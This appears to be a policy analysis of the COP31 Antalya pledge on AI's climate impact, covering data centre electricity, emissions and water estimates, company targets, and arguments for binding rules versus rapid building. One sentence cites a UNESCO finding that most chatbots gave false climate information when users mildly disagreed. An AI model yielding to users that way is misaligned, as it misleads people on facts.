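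The case for a voluntary pledge is reasonable. A negotiated decision on AI's electricity use would have needed the consent of oil producers and of countries racing to build data centres, and the Antalya Pact failed under the consensus rule six days after the launch. A voluntary pledge lets willing governments start at once and agree on how to measure AI's footprint, which any later law would need. The main text calls the choice of commitments "an initial step" and welcomes further ones, which leaves room to strengthen the pledge.

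Kacır defended the flexible wording. In a speech that Anadolu Ajansı reported, he said every country should have the opportunity to develop and use AI according to its own needs and development priorities. He presented the pledge's attention to national circumstances as a merit, because it gives governments, industry, investors and researchers a framework within which they can all make concrete commitments. He also said that the future of AI cannot simply be left to the natural course of technology, and he presented the voluntary pledge as a way to steer it.

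Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the ITU, put more weight on who benefits. In the ITU's announcement, she said AI must be used responsibly and that the pledge would encourage innovation that helps everyone, "especially the most climate-vulnerable nations". The part of the pledge that supports her claim is the area on finance and computing capacity, which is also a plausible reason for a small country with no AI industry to sign.

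Kurum's reasons had more to do with industry. THISDAY's *COP31 Launches AI Pledge, Green Industrialisation Drive to Advance Climate Action* (2026) describes the pledge as one item in a package that the presidency presented that day. The package also included a scheme to move AI-based clean technologies from pilot projects to commercial use, a compact on low-emission industrial production, and a facility that helps the least developed countries prepare green industrial projects and find finance for them. Industry causes about a quarter of global emissions. Kurum said that AI and clean technologies could let manufacturers and farmers keep growing without using proportionally more materials and energy. He also wanted AI's own growth to be powered responsibly, but he saw AI mainly as a tool for a cleaner economy and wanted more of it.

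The momentum argument depends on who joins later. One large cloud company or one country with many data centres could make a real difference to emissions, while ten more universities would barely affect them. The pledge's easy terms have not yet attracted many such large participants. Alibaba and South Korea are the main exceptions, and each sets a precedent for its competitors or neighbours. If the signatories at COP32 are still mostly small countries, think tanks and non-governmental organisations, it will be hard to argue that a soft text was the way to bring in the rest.

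### Türkiye's own plan

Türkiye itself plans to build many more data centres. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan announced an AI action plan in June 2026, and Kacır summarised it at the launch of the pledge. By 2030 the government wants at least one gigawatt of data centre capacity and at least $10 billion of investment, most of it private. It aims to supply at least 60% of the centres' electricity from low-carbon sources through long-term purchase agreements, and says it will prioritise energy and water efficiency. The plan also includes AI development zones and pilot projects in factories, which should improve productivity or quality by at least 10%.

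The 60% target is above the current world average of about 42%, counting renewables and nuclear power together, but well short of the fully renewable supply that Guterres wanted by the same year.

The other 40% comes to a little over 2.4 terawatt-hours of electricity a year for one gigawatt of data centres at an average load of 70%. Generating all of it in efficient gas plants would emit about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while coal would emit nearly two and a half million. Actual emissions would depend on which plants run more to supply the new sites.

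Türkiye would be keeping to the pledge throughout. Its plan includes a clean energy share, an interest in efficiency and a date, which is more than the pledge requires. The plan also helps explain why Türkiye sponsored a text that leaves so much room for national priorities, since a strict pledge would have limited its own expansion. But Türkiye has shown that a government can set itself a percentage and a year, and the main text could have invited every signatory to do the same.

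### Stiell's demands beside the text

Stiell wanted companies to go further than the pledge does. The table compares his demands with the pledge's main text, which applies to all signatories, and includes the options for countries where relevant.

| What Stiell asked for | What the pledge contains | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credible climate targets in line with the Paris goals | A shared ambition to make AI "part of the climate solution", with no targets for signatories | Missing |
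| Renewable power | A rising share of "zero- and low-emission energy"; countries can choose to require such energy (B1) | Diluted |
| New clean generation as demand grows | Grid connections that let increases in demand "be met sustainably" | Diluted |
| No extra cost for households | "Appropriately allocating infrastructure costs" | Diluted |
| No escape from the grid's limits through on-site gas plants | No mention of on-site generation | Missing |
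| Greater efficiency | Efficient cooling and efficient use of energy and water | Met |
| Lower total emissions as a result | No mention of the industry's total emissions | Missing |
| Disclosure of energy and water use | Support for "assessment and reporting"; countries can choose to request data on energy and environmental impact (A1) | Diluted |
| A meaningful voice for communities | No mention of the people who live near data centres | Missing |
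| A share of the benefits for developing countries | Support with finance, computing capacity, data and training, but no amounts | Largely met in wording |

The change from renewable to low-emission energy probably does the least harm of these dilutions, since it mainly lets in nuclear power. But the main text does not define "low-emission", and a company might apply the term to a gas plant that captures half of its carbon dioxide. A limit in grams per kilowatt-hour would have settled whether such a plant qualifies.

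The weak wording on new generation matters more. Even if a country ticked B1 and passed a law requiring every data centre to run on clean power, a company could comply by buying power from a hydroelectric dam running since the 1970s. Stiell's demand would rule this out.

Of Stiell's demands that the pledge omits entirely, cutting total emissions and giving communities a voice would restrict the industry most. A company that had to cut its total emissions could not grow faster than it cleaned up its power, and a town with a real say might refuse a data centre. The pledge comes closest to Stiell's demands on efficiency, which saves companies money, and on help for developing countries, for which nobody has to promise an amount. The drafters may have left out the hardest demands to attract large companies. If so, they gave up a lot, and Alibaba is the only large company they have attracted so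 far.

The pledge also leaves out the risk that AI will mislead people about climate change. The Priorities for Action on AI and Climate Information Integrity, a separate text launched in Antalya on 13 November, covers that risk. It comes from an initiative chaired jointly by the UN, its cultural agency UNESCO, and Brazil. Global Issues reported that the text calls on AI companies to assess how their systems affect the reliability of climate information and to publish the findings. It also calls on governments to include the subject in their AI strategies and climate plans. One concern is that AI-generated pictures and videos can spread faster than official warnings during a disaster. Another is that companies expect the public to believe their claims about AI's footprint without the data to check them, so the text also calls on them to disclose their energy use and their carbon, water and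 land footprints. On disclosure, it is much closer than the pledge to what Guterres and Stiell wanted, although it too depends on companies' willingness to comply.

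## The case for binding rules and the case for building quickly

Stiell and the pledge's sponsors want AI to keep growing and hope companies will choose to clean up its power supply. Many campaigners think companies will do so only if they are legally required to, and some want construction to stop first. The US government and several leading AI companies worry more about running short of electricity, and want permits issued and power plants built sooner.

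### Campaigners and the "green stamp"

Beyond Fossil Fuels, a coalition that campaigns for a fully renewable power supply in Europe by 2035, rejected the pledge on the day of its launch. In an AFP report carried by eNCA, its corporate campaigner, Jill McArdle, called the pledge a "distraction" with vague promises and said it risked giving large technology companies "a green stamp" without making them deal with the climate impact of their infrastructure. According to Haberler's *Beyond Fossil Fuels, Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'nde yeterli güvence görmüyor* (2026), the coalition also said the pledge lacked firm assurances on data centres' energy use and their dependence on fossil fuels.

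The pledge could do real harm as a stamp of approval. A developer could cite its signature at a planning hearing, or tell a minister that the industry is already dealing with the problem and doesn't need a law. The danger is mostly theoretical for now, because Alibaba is the only big technology company that has signed, but it will grow if the ITU persuades others to join on the same terms.

The coalition objects to more than the pledge's wording. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026), a briefing from late October, argued that the world needs to use less energy as well as emit less carbon. The coalition supports an immediate moratorium on large data centres in Europe, which more than 100 organisations have demanded, according to Euronews' *En Europe, plus de 100 organisations réclament un moratoire* (2026). Turki's *Action Against Data Centers Goes Europe-Wide This Weekend*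 (2026) described protests planned for 6 and 7 November, just before COP31 opened, including one against a data centre in southern Berlin. The campaign's website, Stop Dirty Data Centres, has its slogan in 14 languages.

The campaigners want to stop construction, rather than simply require clean power, because they say clean power is scarce. The Green Web Foundation, a non-profit that works for a fossil-free internet, argues that data centres are taking renewable electricity that other sectors need to cut their own emissions. It wants data centres to use only new and additional renewable power, and it also supports limits on building them.

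A moratorium in Europe alone could raise global emissions if companies built the same data centres in countries with dirtier grids. It would protect European energy bills and reservoirs more reliably than it would protect the climate. A short halt could still be worthwhile if governments used the time to write rules for later sites.

The European Commission, by contrast, has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that aims to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. *Big tech/big threat*, a December 2026 report by the coalition Beyond Fossil Fuels, questions the forecasts behind that aim. It also objects that no comprehensive assessment has examined the economic consequences or who will bear the costs.

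### Rules without a halt

The World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation based in Washington, was milder. Evan Tachovsky, its chief data and AI officer, said in WRI's statement that the pledge "sets the right direction of travel" but lacks the accountability mechanisms to put countries and companies on a better path. He welcomed its support for AI in developing countries, provided real money follows. He objected that it does not commit anyone to involving communities in decisions about data centres and has no safeguards for water and air quality.

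Besides carbon dioxide, gas turbines and diesel backup generators emit nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which harm people living nearby. Buying wind power in another region doesn't protect them from this pollution.

Tachovsky named four requirements:

- clean energy for data centres;
- mandatory disclosure, covering AI companies' energy and water use and their "system impacts", which presumably include effects on the wider grid;
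- payment by the companies for their own grid upgrades;
- a genuine role for local communities "from day one".

Most of these would turn a soft commitment in the pledge into a requirement. Signatories now promise to support reporting and to allocate grid costs "appropriately", whereas Tachovsky would require companies to report and to pay the grid costs. But he would keep the pledge and build on it. He suggested that leading countries and companies add these requirements themselves, and he saw the first stocktake, at COP32, as a chance to introduce real accountability.

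Environmental groups at COP30 had gone further. They wanted governments to require public interest tests for proposed data centres and 100% on-site renewable energy, according to an AP report in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025). Such a test would presumably make a developer show that a project would do the public more good than harm before it could get a permit.

The on-site rule is much stricter than it sounds. Solar farms produce on average about a fifth of their peak output, so a data centre drawing 100 megawatts would need about 500 megawatts of panels. These would cover roughly ten square kilometres, and the site would also need batteries for nights and cloudy weeks. Few places near a city have that much land. A rule requiring new renewable plants on the same grid would provide much of the same benefit more cheaply.

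National rules also have a limit, because a country that acts alone may lose investment to one with laxer rules. Luã Cruz of Idec, a Brazilian consumer institute, told UN News (2025) that many data centre operators look for places with "minimal environmental regulation and generous tax exemptions". The risk of losing investment is a good argument for a common international standard, and it helps explain why governments hesitate. Some have acted anyway. Cruz pointed to a Dutch moratorium on new data centres.

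### "No more pledges"

Climate Action Against Disinformation (CAAD), a coalition that tracks misleading claims about the climate, issued a report on AI a week before Stiell's speech. Ketan Joshi, a clean energy analyst who wrote one chapter, gave its conclusion in a social media thread: "No more pledges, promises or principles." Joshi (2026) called for regulation instead and thought public support for it had never been greater. Kate Cell, who co-chairs CAAD's policy work, said governments should require transparency, credible emissions cuts and accountability for the real-world effects of companies' operations.

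CAAD bases its case on the companies' record. It calculated that big technology companies overshot their own climate targets by 310 million tonnes between 2022 and 2025. By its figures, Google's emissions were about four times its target, Microsoft's two and a half times and Amazon's roughly double. These multiples depend on an assumed path for emissions, because the companies' main targets are for 2030 or 2040. If the path puts most of the cuts in later years, the overshoot is smaller. The Google figure is also "unadjusted", which probably means it ignores the reductions the company claims for buying clean power.

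CAAD also distrusts the promise that AI's future benefits to the climate will make up for the harm it does now. In February, Joshi (2026) argued in *The AI Climate Hoax* that most of the claimed benefits come from older, narrower kinds of AI, while chatbots and other generative AI are driving the construction. CAAD's *Big Tech "Selling Us Hope While Hiding The Harms From Us"*, a newsletter sent from COP31 on 17 November, takes its title from a comment its author made to the Associated Press. It also cites a UNESCO report in which eight out of ten chatbots began giving false information when users mildly disagreed with them about climate facts.

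The newsletter welcomed the first draft of the Antalya Pact because paragraph 45 recognised reliable information as essential to climate action, but complained that the paragraph was only declaratory and had no enforcement mechanism. Parties did not adopt even that paragraph. Campaigners who want binding rules on AI can therefore expect little from the COP itself, and most of their demands are really for national governments or the EU.

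### Washington's case for building

The Trump administration doesn't accept that climate goals should limit AI's growth. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House rejected "radical climate dogma" and summed up its policy as "Build, Baby, Build!" It argued that American generating capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China was rapidly expanding its grid, and that environmental permits made it nearly impossible to build at the necessary speed.

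The plan proposed exempting more data centre projects from detailed environmental review and opening federal land to them. It also proposed keeping existing power plants from closing early and giving grid priority to plants that can run on demand, which favours gas, nuclear and geothermal power over wind and solar. On the same day, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centres. It revoked an order from Joe Biden's last week in office that required companies building AI data centres on certain federal sites to add enough new clean power to supply them. That short-lived requirement was a version of what Stiell asked for in Antalya.

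Vice-President JD Vance made the case for building quickly at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, telling other governments that the AI future would be "won by building", starting with reliable power plants. A month later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, described climate change as a side effect of building the modern world. In this view, warming does real harm, but the benefits of cheap energy outweigh it. That position doesn't depend on AI ever reducing carbon emissions.

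*COP31 and the US' Climate Divide* (Villares, 2026) describes a growing split between federal policy and the states that are still trying to cut emissions. The split matters for AI because states regulate much of the electricity industry.

### Why companies don't want to wait

Companies can build a data centre in a year or two, but a major power line often takes ten. In Hot Topics' *COP 30 Brazil*, Karl Havard of Nscale, which operates data centres, compared the AI and power industries to "two rabbits running at different paces". He said renewable energy was not arriving as fast as the AI industry needs it.

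Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told US senators in May 2025 that the cost of AI would eventually converge with the cost of energy. If he is right, a company with too little power will find it hard to compensate in other ways. In *Build AI in America* (July 2025), Anthropic estimated that the US AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of capacity by 2028, and asked the government for faster permits and grid connections. At an average load of 70%, that capacity would use a little over 300 terawatt-hours a year, or about 7% of current US electricity use.

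The mismatch in speed explains why developers turn to gas turbines. It's a weaker argument for permanent gas plants, which can run for 30 years or more, long after the queue for grid connections has cleared.

The companies also present themselves as the customers that clean energy needs. The first plants of a new type, such as small nuclear reactors, cost more than later ones, and banks are reluctant to finance them. If a rich company agrees in advance to buy the electricity for 15 or 20 years, the developer can borrow against the contract, and later plants may become cheaper for everyone. DLA Piper's *COP30 technology's promise and paradox* (2025) accepts that such deals can bring clean technologies to market sooner. But the law firm warns that much of the new capacity serves data centres and does little for the wider grid, that smaller buyers may be priced out, and that some utilities are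 keeping fossil fuel plants open longer to meet the demand.

Another argument for building quickly is that AI will speed up the fight against climate change. An AP report in the Jamaica Gleaner noted that technology companies and a handful of countries promoted AI at COP30 for running power grids and helping farmers. Google has publicised an estimate, made with the consultancy BCG, that AI could help cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, went further in October 2024, saying that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back.

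Schmidt's bet makes sense only if slower construction would delay the useful kinds of AI. If Joshi is right that the climate benefits come mostly from small, specialised models, governments could limit the largest data centres and lose little. They would lose much more from the delay if the benefits come from powerful general models that can do scientific research.

### The race with China

OpenAI made the argument about rivals most directly in an October 2025 letter to the White House. It wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. It called this an "electron gap" and urged the United States to add 100 gigawatts a year. The reasoning is that whoever has the most electricity can train and run the most AI, and will gain economic and military advantages from it. A country that slows down alone would lose those advantages, and the emissions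 would happen elsewhere.

The comparison supports building quickly but not building gas, since more than 80% of the capacity China added that year was wind and solar. The gap in electricity generated is therefore smaller than the gap in capacity, but China evidently added these plants very quickly.

Other governments also worry about falling behind but do not share Washington's energy policy. The European Commission's plan to triple capacity is part of a debate about competing with the US and China. In its economic strategy, South Korea names AI, renewable energy and an "energy highway" (a large expansion of the grid) as engines of growth, according to Energy Tracker Asia's *Special focus on AI and climate change at COP30*. Kim Sung-hwan, the country's climate minister, said moving from coal to clean power would make businesses more competitive. South Korea also signed the Antalya pledge,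 so a government can put growth first and still see some value in a common text.

### The companies' climate targets

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta set net-zero targets or stronger ones between 2019 and 2021, before the AI boom. A company reaches net zero when it removes as much carbon from the air as it still emits. The younger AI companies have not made comparable commitments.

| Company | Main targets | Later changes |
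| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | Dropped a separate 2030 goal for deliveries in 2023; added a target for the carbon intensity of its electricity in 2026 |
| Google | Net zero by 2030, with carbon-free power at every hour on every grid it uses | Stopped claiming to be carbon neutral in 2023, after giving up mass purchases of carbon offsets |
| Microsoft | Carbon negative by 2030, meaning that it removes more than it emits, with zero-carbon power at all hours | Its president, Brad Smith, said in 2024 that AI had made the goal far more distant |
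| Meta | Net zero by 2030 | In November 2026 Joshi suspected that it might publish no emissions data this year |
| OpenAI | No public net-zero date by the end of 2025 | None |
| Anthropic | In 2024, a goal of net-zero climate impact each year through carbon credits | None announced by the end of 2025 |

Using the image of a moonshot, Smith said the moon was now about five times as far away as in 2020. He still opposed slowing AI down and wanted faster work on making it sustainable. Anthropic's goal was of a different kind, because carbon credits pay for emissions cuts elsewhere and do not change a data centre's own power supply.

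*Amazon se compromete a reducir las emisiones de carbono* (EcoPortal, 2026) reported during COP31 that Amazon had set a new target for cutting its carbon intensity. Amazon had already announced that it matched all its 2023 electricity use with renewable energy, and by that measure it should have no need for further cuts. The new target therefore probably counts carbon in a way that gives less credit for renewable energy contracts, which would make it a more honest measure.

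Shareholders are one source of pressure to keep these promises. *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* notes that some shareholders of companies such as Amazon are concerned about data centres' environmental impact and public opposition to them.

### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

- How much electricity, carbon and water does AI use, and how quickly are the totals rising?
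- Does AI prevent more emissions than its data centres cause?
- Do the climate benefits come from the same kinds of AI that are driving the construction?
- Can new clean power arrive as quickly as new data centres?
- Do the companies' contracts create additional clean power, or take it from other buyers?
- Do households pay part of the cost of new power lines and plants?
- Will developing countries share in the benefits, or mainly bear the costs?
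- Would limits in one country reduce emissions, or move them to another?
- Do voluntary pledges change what companies do?

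## How much electricity, carbon and water AI uses

Nobody meters AI's electricity use worldwide, so every global total is an estimate. The most detailed comes from the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), which puts the consumption of all data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's electricity and 17% more than in 2024. AI-focused data centres, which are full of specialised chips, used 50% more than in 2024, a figure the Antalya pledge cites.

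Much of the work data centres do, such as storing photographs, running banks' accounts and streaming films, has nothing to do with AI. Spencer and Singh expect AI-focused data centres to more than triple their electricity use by 2030, to around 465 terawatt-hours. That implies they used roughly 150 terawatt-hours in 2025, or about 30% of the total for all data centres. A 50% rise to that level means they added about 50 terawatt-hours, out of the roughly 70 added by data centres of all kinds. AI was therefore probably behind most of the growth in 2025, even though it accounted for less than a third of consumption.

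The UN University's water institute, based in Canada, published the other main estimate in June. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) puts data centres' electricity consumption at 448 terawatt-hours in 2025. A country using that much would have ranked 11th in the world, and by 2030 data centres would rank sixth. Three weeks later, Guterres said in London that data centres could soon use more electricity than all but five countries, which matches this ranking.

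| | Spencer and Singh | Aczel and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All data centres, 2025 | 485 TWh | 448 TWh |
| All data centres, 2030 | 945 TWh (range 833 to 1,008) | 945 TWh |
| AI's part, 2025 | About 150 TWh, in AI-focused data centres | About 90 TWh (20% of the total) |
| AI's part, 2030 | About 465 TWh, in AI-focused data centres | 378 TWh (40% of the total) |

The totals for 2030 are identical to the terawatt-hour, so the UN University team most likely took its figure from the IEA, which had already published a similar projection in 2025. The match is therefore little reason to be more confident in the figure.

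Estimates of AI's share differ because they measure different things. The IEA counts everything an AI-focused data centre uses, but leaves out AI that runs on ordinary servers elsewhere. The UN University counts AI workloads wherever they run, so it would count fraud detection software on a bank's own servers, while the IEA would not.

Publicity about these studies often presents figures for all data centres as figures for AI. The UN's press release on the June study, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), said that AI's water use would match the needs of 1.3 billion people by 2030, but the study's figure is for all data centres. If AI accounts for 40% of their electricity, its share of the water would match the needs of about 520 million people.

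### How the IEA gets its figure

The IEA's model starts with the servers that manufacturers ship each year. Analysts add up the machines still in use, estimate how much power each one draws, and multiply by the overhead for cooling and other equipment. They do the same for storage drives and network equipment.

A server draws power even when idle. The model therefore starts with the server's idle power and adds a share of the gap between idle and full power, depending on how busy the server is. For example, a server that draws 2 kilowatts when idle and 10 at full power draws an average of 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8 kilowatts when it is 60% busy. The average overhead multiplier in 2025 was 1.38, so the data centre needs about 9.4 kilowatts to run this server. If the server is 80% busy, the data centre needs 11.6 kilowatts, almost a quarter more.

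Shipments are a good starting point because manufacturers know what they have sold. It is much less certain how heavily the servers are used, and Spencer and Singh apply estimates from the United States to the whole world.

Company figures provide only a partial check. Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and Meta together used about 110 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly a quarter of the world total. The 110 terawatt-hours includes an estimate for Amazon, whose electricity use Spencer and Singh had to infer from its water figures.

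Their range for 2030 is narrow, from 833 terawatt-hours of consumption if AI spreads slowly and investment weakens to 1,008 if adoption is faster than expected. The main reason is that shortages limit how fast anyone can build. Memory chip factories can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year until the end of 2027, and a developer who orders a gas turbine now may wait five years for it. These limits should ease with time, so the range for 2035 is much wider, from 942 to 1,637 terawatt-hours.

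### A small share of the world, a large share of some places

Data centres will use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030 and account for slightly less than 10% of the growth in demand until then. Factories, air conditioners and electric cars together will add far more. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust to* (2026) forecasts that world demand will grow by 3.6% this year, or more than 1,100 terawatt-hours, which is over twice what all data centres use.

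Data centres can strain local grids despite their small share of global electricity use, because they cluster in certain places. In some states and cities, they already use 20 to 30% of the electricity. The IEA projects that they will account for almost half of the growth in US electricity demand to 2030 and more than half of Japan's. In the Canadian province of Alberta, developers asked to connect 16 gigawatts of data centres, which is more than the whole province's peak demand. The grid operator temporarily capped these connections at 1.2 gigawatts.

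Data centres in the United States used 224 of the 485 terawatt-hours of electricity that data centres consumed worldwide in 2025, and those in China used 117. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), these two countries will account for nearly 80% of the growth to 2030, and Africa's data centres used less than one kilowatt-hour per inhabitant in 2024. The US figure is above 600 kilowatt-hours per inhabitant.

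*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) estimates that the electricity for US data centres causes about $25 billion in damage from air pollution and greenhouse gases, with a range of $10 billion to $33 billion. Texas and Virginia account for 30% of the damage. In a preliminary comparison, Muller also found that the damage from AI's energy use is small relative to AI's potential productivity gains.

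### Which power plants run the data centres

eNCA reported from COP31 that coal led the mix of power sources for data centres, at about 30%. That mix comes from the IEA's *Energy supply for AI*, part of an April 2025 report with 2024 as its base year, so the data was about two years old by the time of the Antalya summit. It describes the electricity that data centres physically use, based on the grids they are connected to and any plants of their own, so a company's contract with a distant wind farm doesn't change it.

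With this electricity mix, a one-gigawatt data centre running at an average load of 70% would cause about 2.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. It would use about 6.1 terawatt-hours of electricity annually. Coal supplies 30% of the mix at roughly 0.95 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and gas supplies 26% at 0.4, so the average is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.26 × 0.4, or about 0.39 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The site's emissions would be almost the same if gas supplied all of its electricity.

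The same site would have a very different footprint in another country:

| Power mix | Coal | Gas | Renewables | Nuclear | Emissions of the site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World, 2024 | 30% | 26% | 27% | 15% | 2.4 million tonnes |
| United States, 2024 | 15% | Just over 40% | 24% | 20% | 1.9 million tonnes |
| China, 2024 | Nearly 70% | A few per cent at most | Nearly 20% | Nearly 10% | 4.1 million tonnes |
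| World, 2030 (projection) | 20% | 30% | Just over a third | Just over a tenth | 1.9 million tonnes |

The 70% load is a reasonable assumption for a busy AI site, and Spencer and Singh use it when they model gas plants at data centres. But the average across all data centres was only 48% of installed capacity in 2025. At that level the site would use 4.2 terawatt-hours and cause emissions of about 1.6 million tonnes. Multiplying an announced gigawatt by every hour of the year gives a total about twice what an average data centre of that size would use.

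In Spencer and Singh's projection, the electricity mix for data centres is cleaner in 2030 than today, but fossil fuels still supply about half of a total that has more than doubled since 2024. Coal and gas plants generated roughly 260 terawatt-hours for data centres in 2024 and would generate more than 500 in 2030, so pollution would increase even though each kilowatt-hour would be cleaner.

The IEA also no longer expects emissions from data centres' electricity to fall after 2030. Its 2025 report projected that they would peak at around 320 million tonnes by 2030 and ease to 300 million by 2035. A year later, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected that they would double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035. That would still be only about 2% of the emissions from the world's power plants.

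The UN University's carbon figures are higher, at 189 million tonnes in 2025 and 399 million in 2030. Both work out at 0.42 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, so the team seems to have assumed that electricity won't get any cleaner by 2030. That probably makes its 2030 figure too high, unless new gas plants for AI offset cleaner electricity on the rest of the grid.

### American emissions before and after the boom

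On the day of Stiell's speech, Harvard University researchers published a study of about 400 of the largest data centres in the United States. These sites emitted more greenhouse gas than Denmark in a year before the AI boom had really begun, according to The Energy Mix's *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution as Climate Talks Unveil* (2026). The researchers had no meter readings for the sites, so they estimated electricity use at 68 to 99 terawatt-hours, depending on how heavily they assumed the sites were loaded.

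*Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same Harvard researchers, covered 2,132 data centres of all sizes. It put their emissions at more than 105 million tons in the year to August 2024, about 2% of the US total. Its wider scope explains much of the difference between the two Harvard studies.

It doesn't explain the difference from the IEA. The agency estimates that US data centres used 183 terawatt-hours in 2024. With its American power mix, that would have caused about 55 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly half the earlier Harvard figure. The two sources have similar totals for electricity use, and both put the fossil-fuel share at about 55%, so the difference must lie in how much those fossil plants emitted per unit of electricity. One possible reason is that Harvard's figure includes other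 greenhouse gases as well as carbon dioxide. Another is that its researchers linked data centres to nearby plants that burn more coal than average.

Growth will probably make this dispute less important. E&E News' *3-year study maps CO2 spikes from AI data center boom* describes a *Nature Sustainability* study that found US data centres would add 24 to 44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at the current rate of growth. A few very large projects could account for much of that increase. Fortune (2026) reported that two gas plants in West Texas, one for an Amazon site and one for Microsoft, could together generate more than 10 gigawatts. At a 70% load and 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, they would emit about 25 million tonnes a year.

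### What the companies report

A company can report two quite different emissions figures for the electricity it buys. The location-based figure uses grid averages, and the market-based figure uses the company's contracts. The one-gigawatt site's location-based emissions are 2.4 million tonnes. Its market-based figure falls to 1.2 million if its owner signs contracts for renewable power equal to half of the site's yearly use, and to zero if the contracts cover all of it, though the electricity reaching the building is the same in each case.

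The choice of method makes a large difference for some companies. For its 2024 financial year, Microsoft reported emissions from purchased electricity of about 10 million tonnes when counted by location and less than 0.3 million when counted by contract. The location-based figure had more than doubled since 2020. Spencer and Singh found that data centre companies have signed renewable contracts equivalent to almost half of the sector's electricity consumption.

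Companies also count different emissions in their totals. Google reported 11.5 million tonnes for 2024, 51% more than in 2019, but this total bases electricity emissions on the company's power contracts and leaves out some emissions that Google considers peripheral to its target. Amazon reported about 68 million tonnes for the same year, including emissions from its delivery vans and warehouses. Readers can't tell from these totals which company runs the cleaner data centres or how much of the pollution comes from AI.

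Some researchers therefore do their own calculations. Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers* estimated operators' emissions and found that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, was the largest emitter. The study has a political purpose, since its foreword argues that European customers should avoid American cloud companies as long as they run on dirty power. The finding is plausible because Amazon has the biggest cloud business, but it doesn't show how much Amazon emits per unit of computing.

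The location-based figure is the better guide to whether total emissions are falling, as Stiell demands. It shows whether a company is drawing more electricity from grids that still burn coal and gas, though not whether the company has paid for a new wind farm.

### Ten litres per kilowatt-hour

Aczel and colleagues put the water footprint of data centres' electricity at 4.5 trillion litres in 2025 and 9.3 trillion in 2030. Both figures come to about 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, the study's worldwide average for generating electricity. An Associated Press report, *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026), points out that the study didn't examine the water data centres use for cooling, which is the water most neighbours are worried about.

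If every data centre in the world had removed all its heat by evaporating water, at 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, cooling would have consumed about 0.7 trillion litres in 2025. That is an upper limit, since many sites use closed loops or air, and it is still less than a sixth of the water footprint of the electricity.

Ten litres per kilowatt-hour is also a lot for a power plant. Coal and nuclear plants typically evaporate around two, so the average probably includes evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams and water for growing wood and crops that people burn as fuel. A data centre that runs on hydropower could therefore have a tiny carbon footprint but a huge water footprint. Aczel and colleagues warn that low-carbon electricity does not necessarily use little water or land. They estimate that producing data centres' electricity will take over 14,500 square kilometres of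 land in 2030.

The comparison with 1.3 billion people, the population of sub-Saharan Africa, also needs care. 9.3 trillion litres would give each of them about 20 litres a day, a bare minimum for drinking, cooking and washing. People in rich countries commonly use more than 100 litres a day at home, so the same water would supply fewer than 260 million of them.

### Cheaper tasks and many more of them

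Stiell wanted efficiency to lower total emissions, which happens only if use grows slowly enough. Suppose AI models need 30% less energy per task and people give them 50% more tasks. Total energy use then rises by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). A 43% increase in tasks would cancel the saving.

How much of this is a rebound effect depends on why people use AI more. If all of the additional tasks in the example were done because AI had become cheaper, then efficiency raised energy use. This extreme case is called the Jevons paradox, after the English economist who argued in 1865 that better steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. But if the number of tasks would have grown by 30% anyway, energy use would have risen by 30% without the efficiency gain, rather than by 5%. In that case efficiency still saves energy, but the rebound cancels about a third of the possible saving.

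The recent gains are far larger than 30%. Spencer and Singh report that energy use per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Google said the energy for its median text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours. A 10-watt light bulb uses that much in less than a minute and a half.

AI-focused data centres still used one and a half times as much electricity as the year before. If all their work had become ten times as energy-efficient, that would mean they did about 15 times as much of it. The number of active users at the main AI companies roughly tripled and the companies' revenue grew fivefold, so having more users explains only part of the increase in work.

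People also now ask AI to do harder tasks, which use more electricity. In Spencer and Singh's comparison, a medium-sized model used 0.05 watt-hours to write a short text. The same model used 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much, when it worked as an agent, which plans a job, carries out several steps and reasons about each. The UN University team estimates that generating a long, high-resolution video clip uses more than 415 watt-hours. An agent can also work while its user sleeps, so human attention no longer limits demand.

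Ordinary chat accounts for very little of the total. Spencer and Singh considered a scenario with 10 billion questions a day, about the number of internet searches worldwide, and used a high estimate of one watt-hour per question. That comes to around 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of the electricity data centres use. A person who stops asking a chatbot for recipes will therefore save almost no electricity, but a company could noticeably increase electricity use by putting an AI video at the top of every search page.

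These figures don't separate the rebound from growth that would have happened anyway. Some people use AI more because it is cheap, and others because it can do more than before. Stiell's demand applies in both cases, because the effect on the climate depends on total emissions, but the distinction matters for policy. If most of the growth is a rebound, a higher price for electricity or carbon would restrain it, and subsidies for efficient chips might achieve little.

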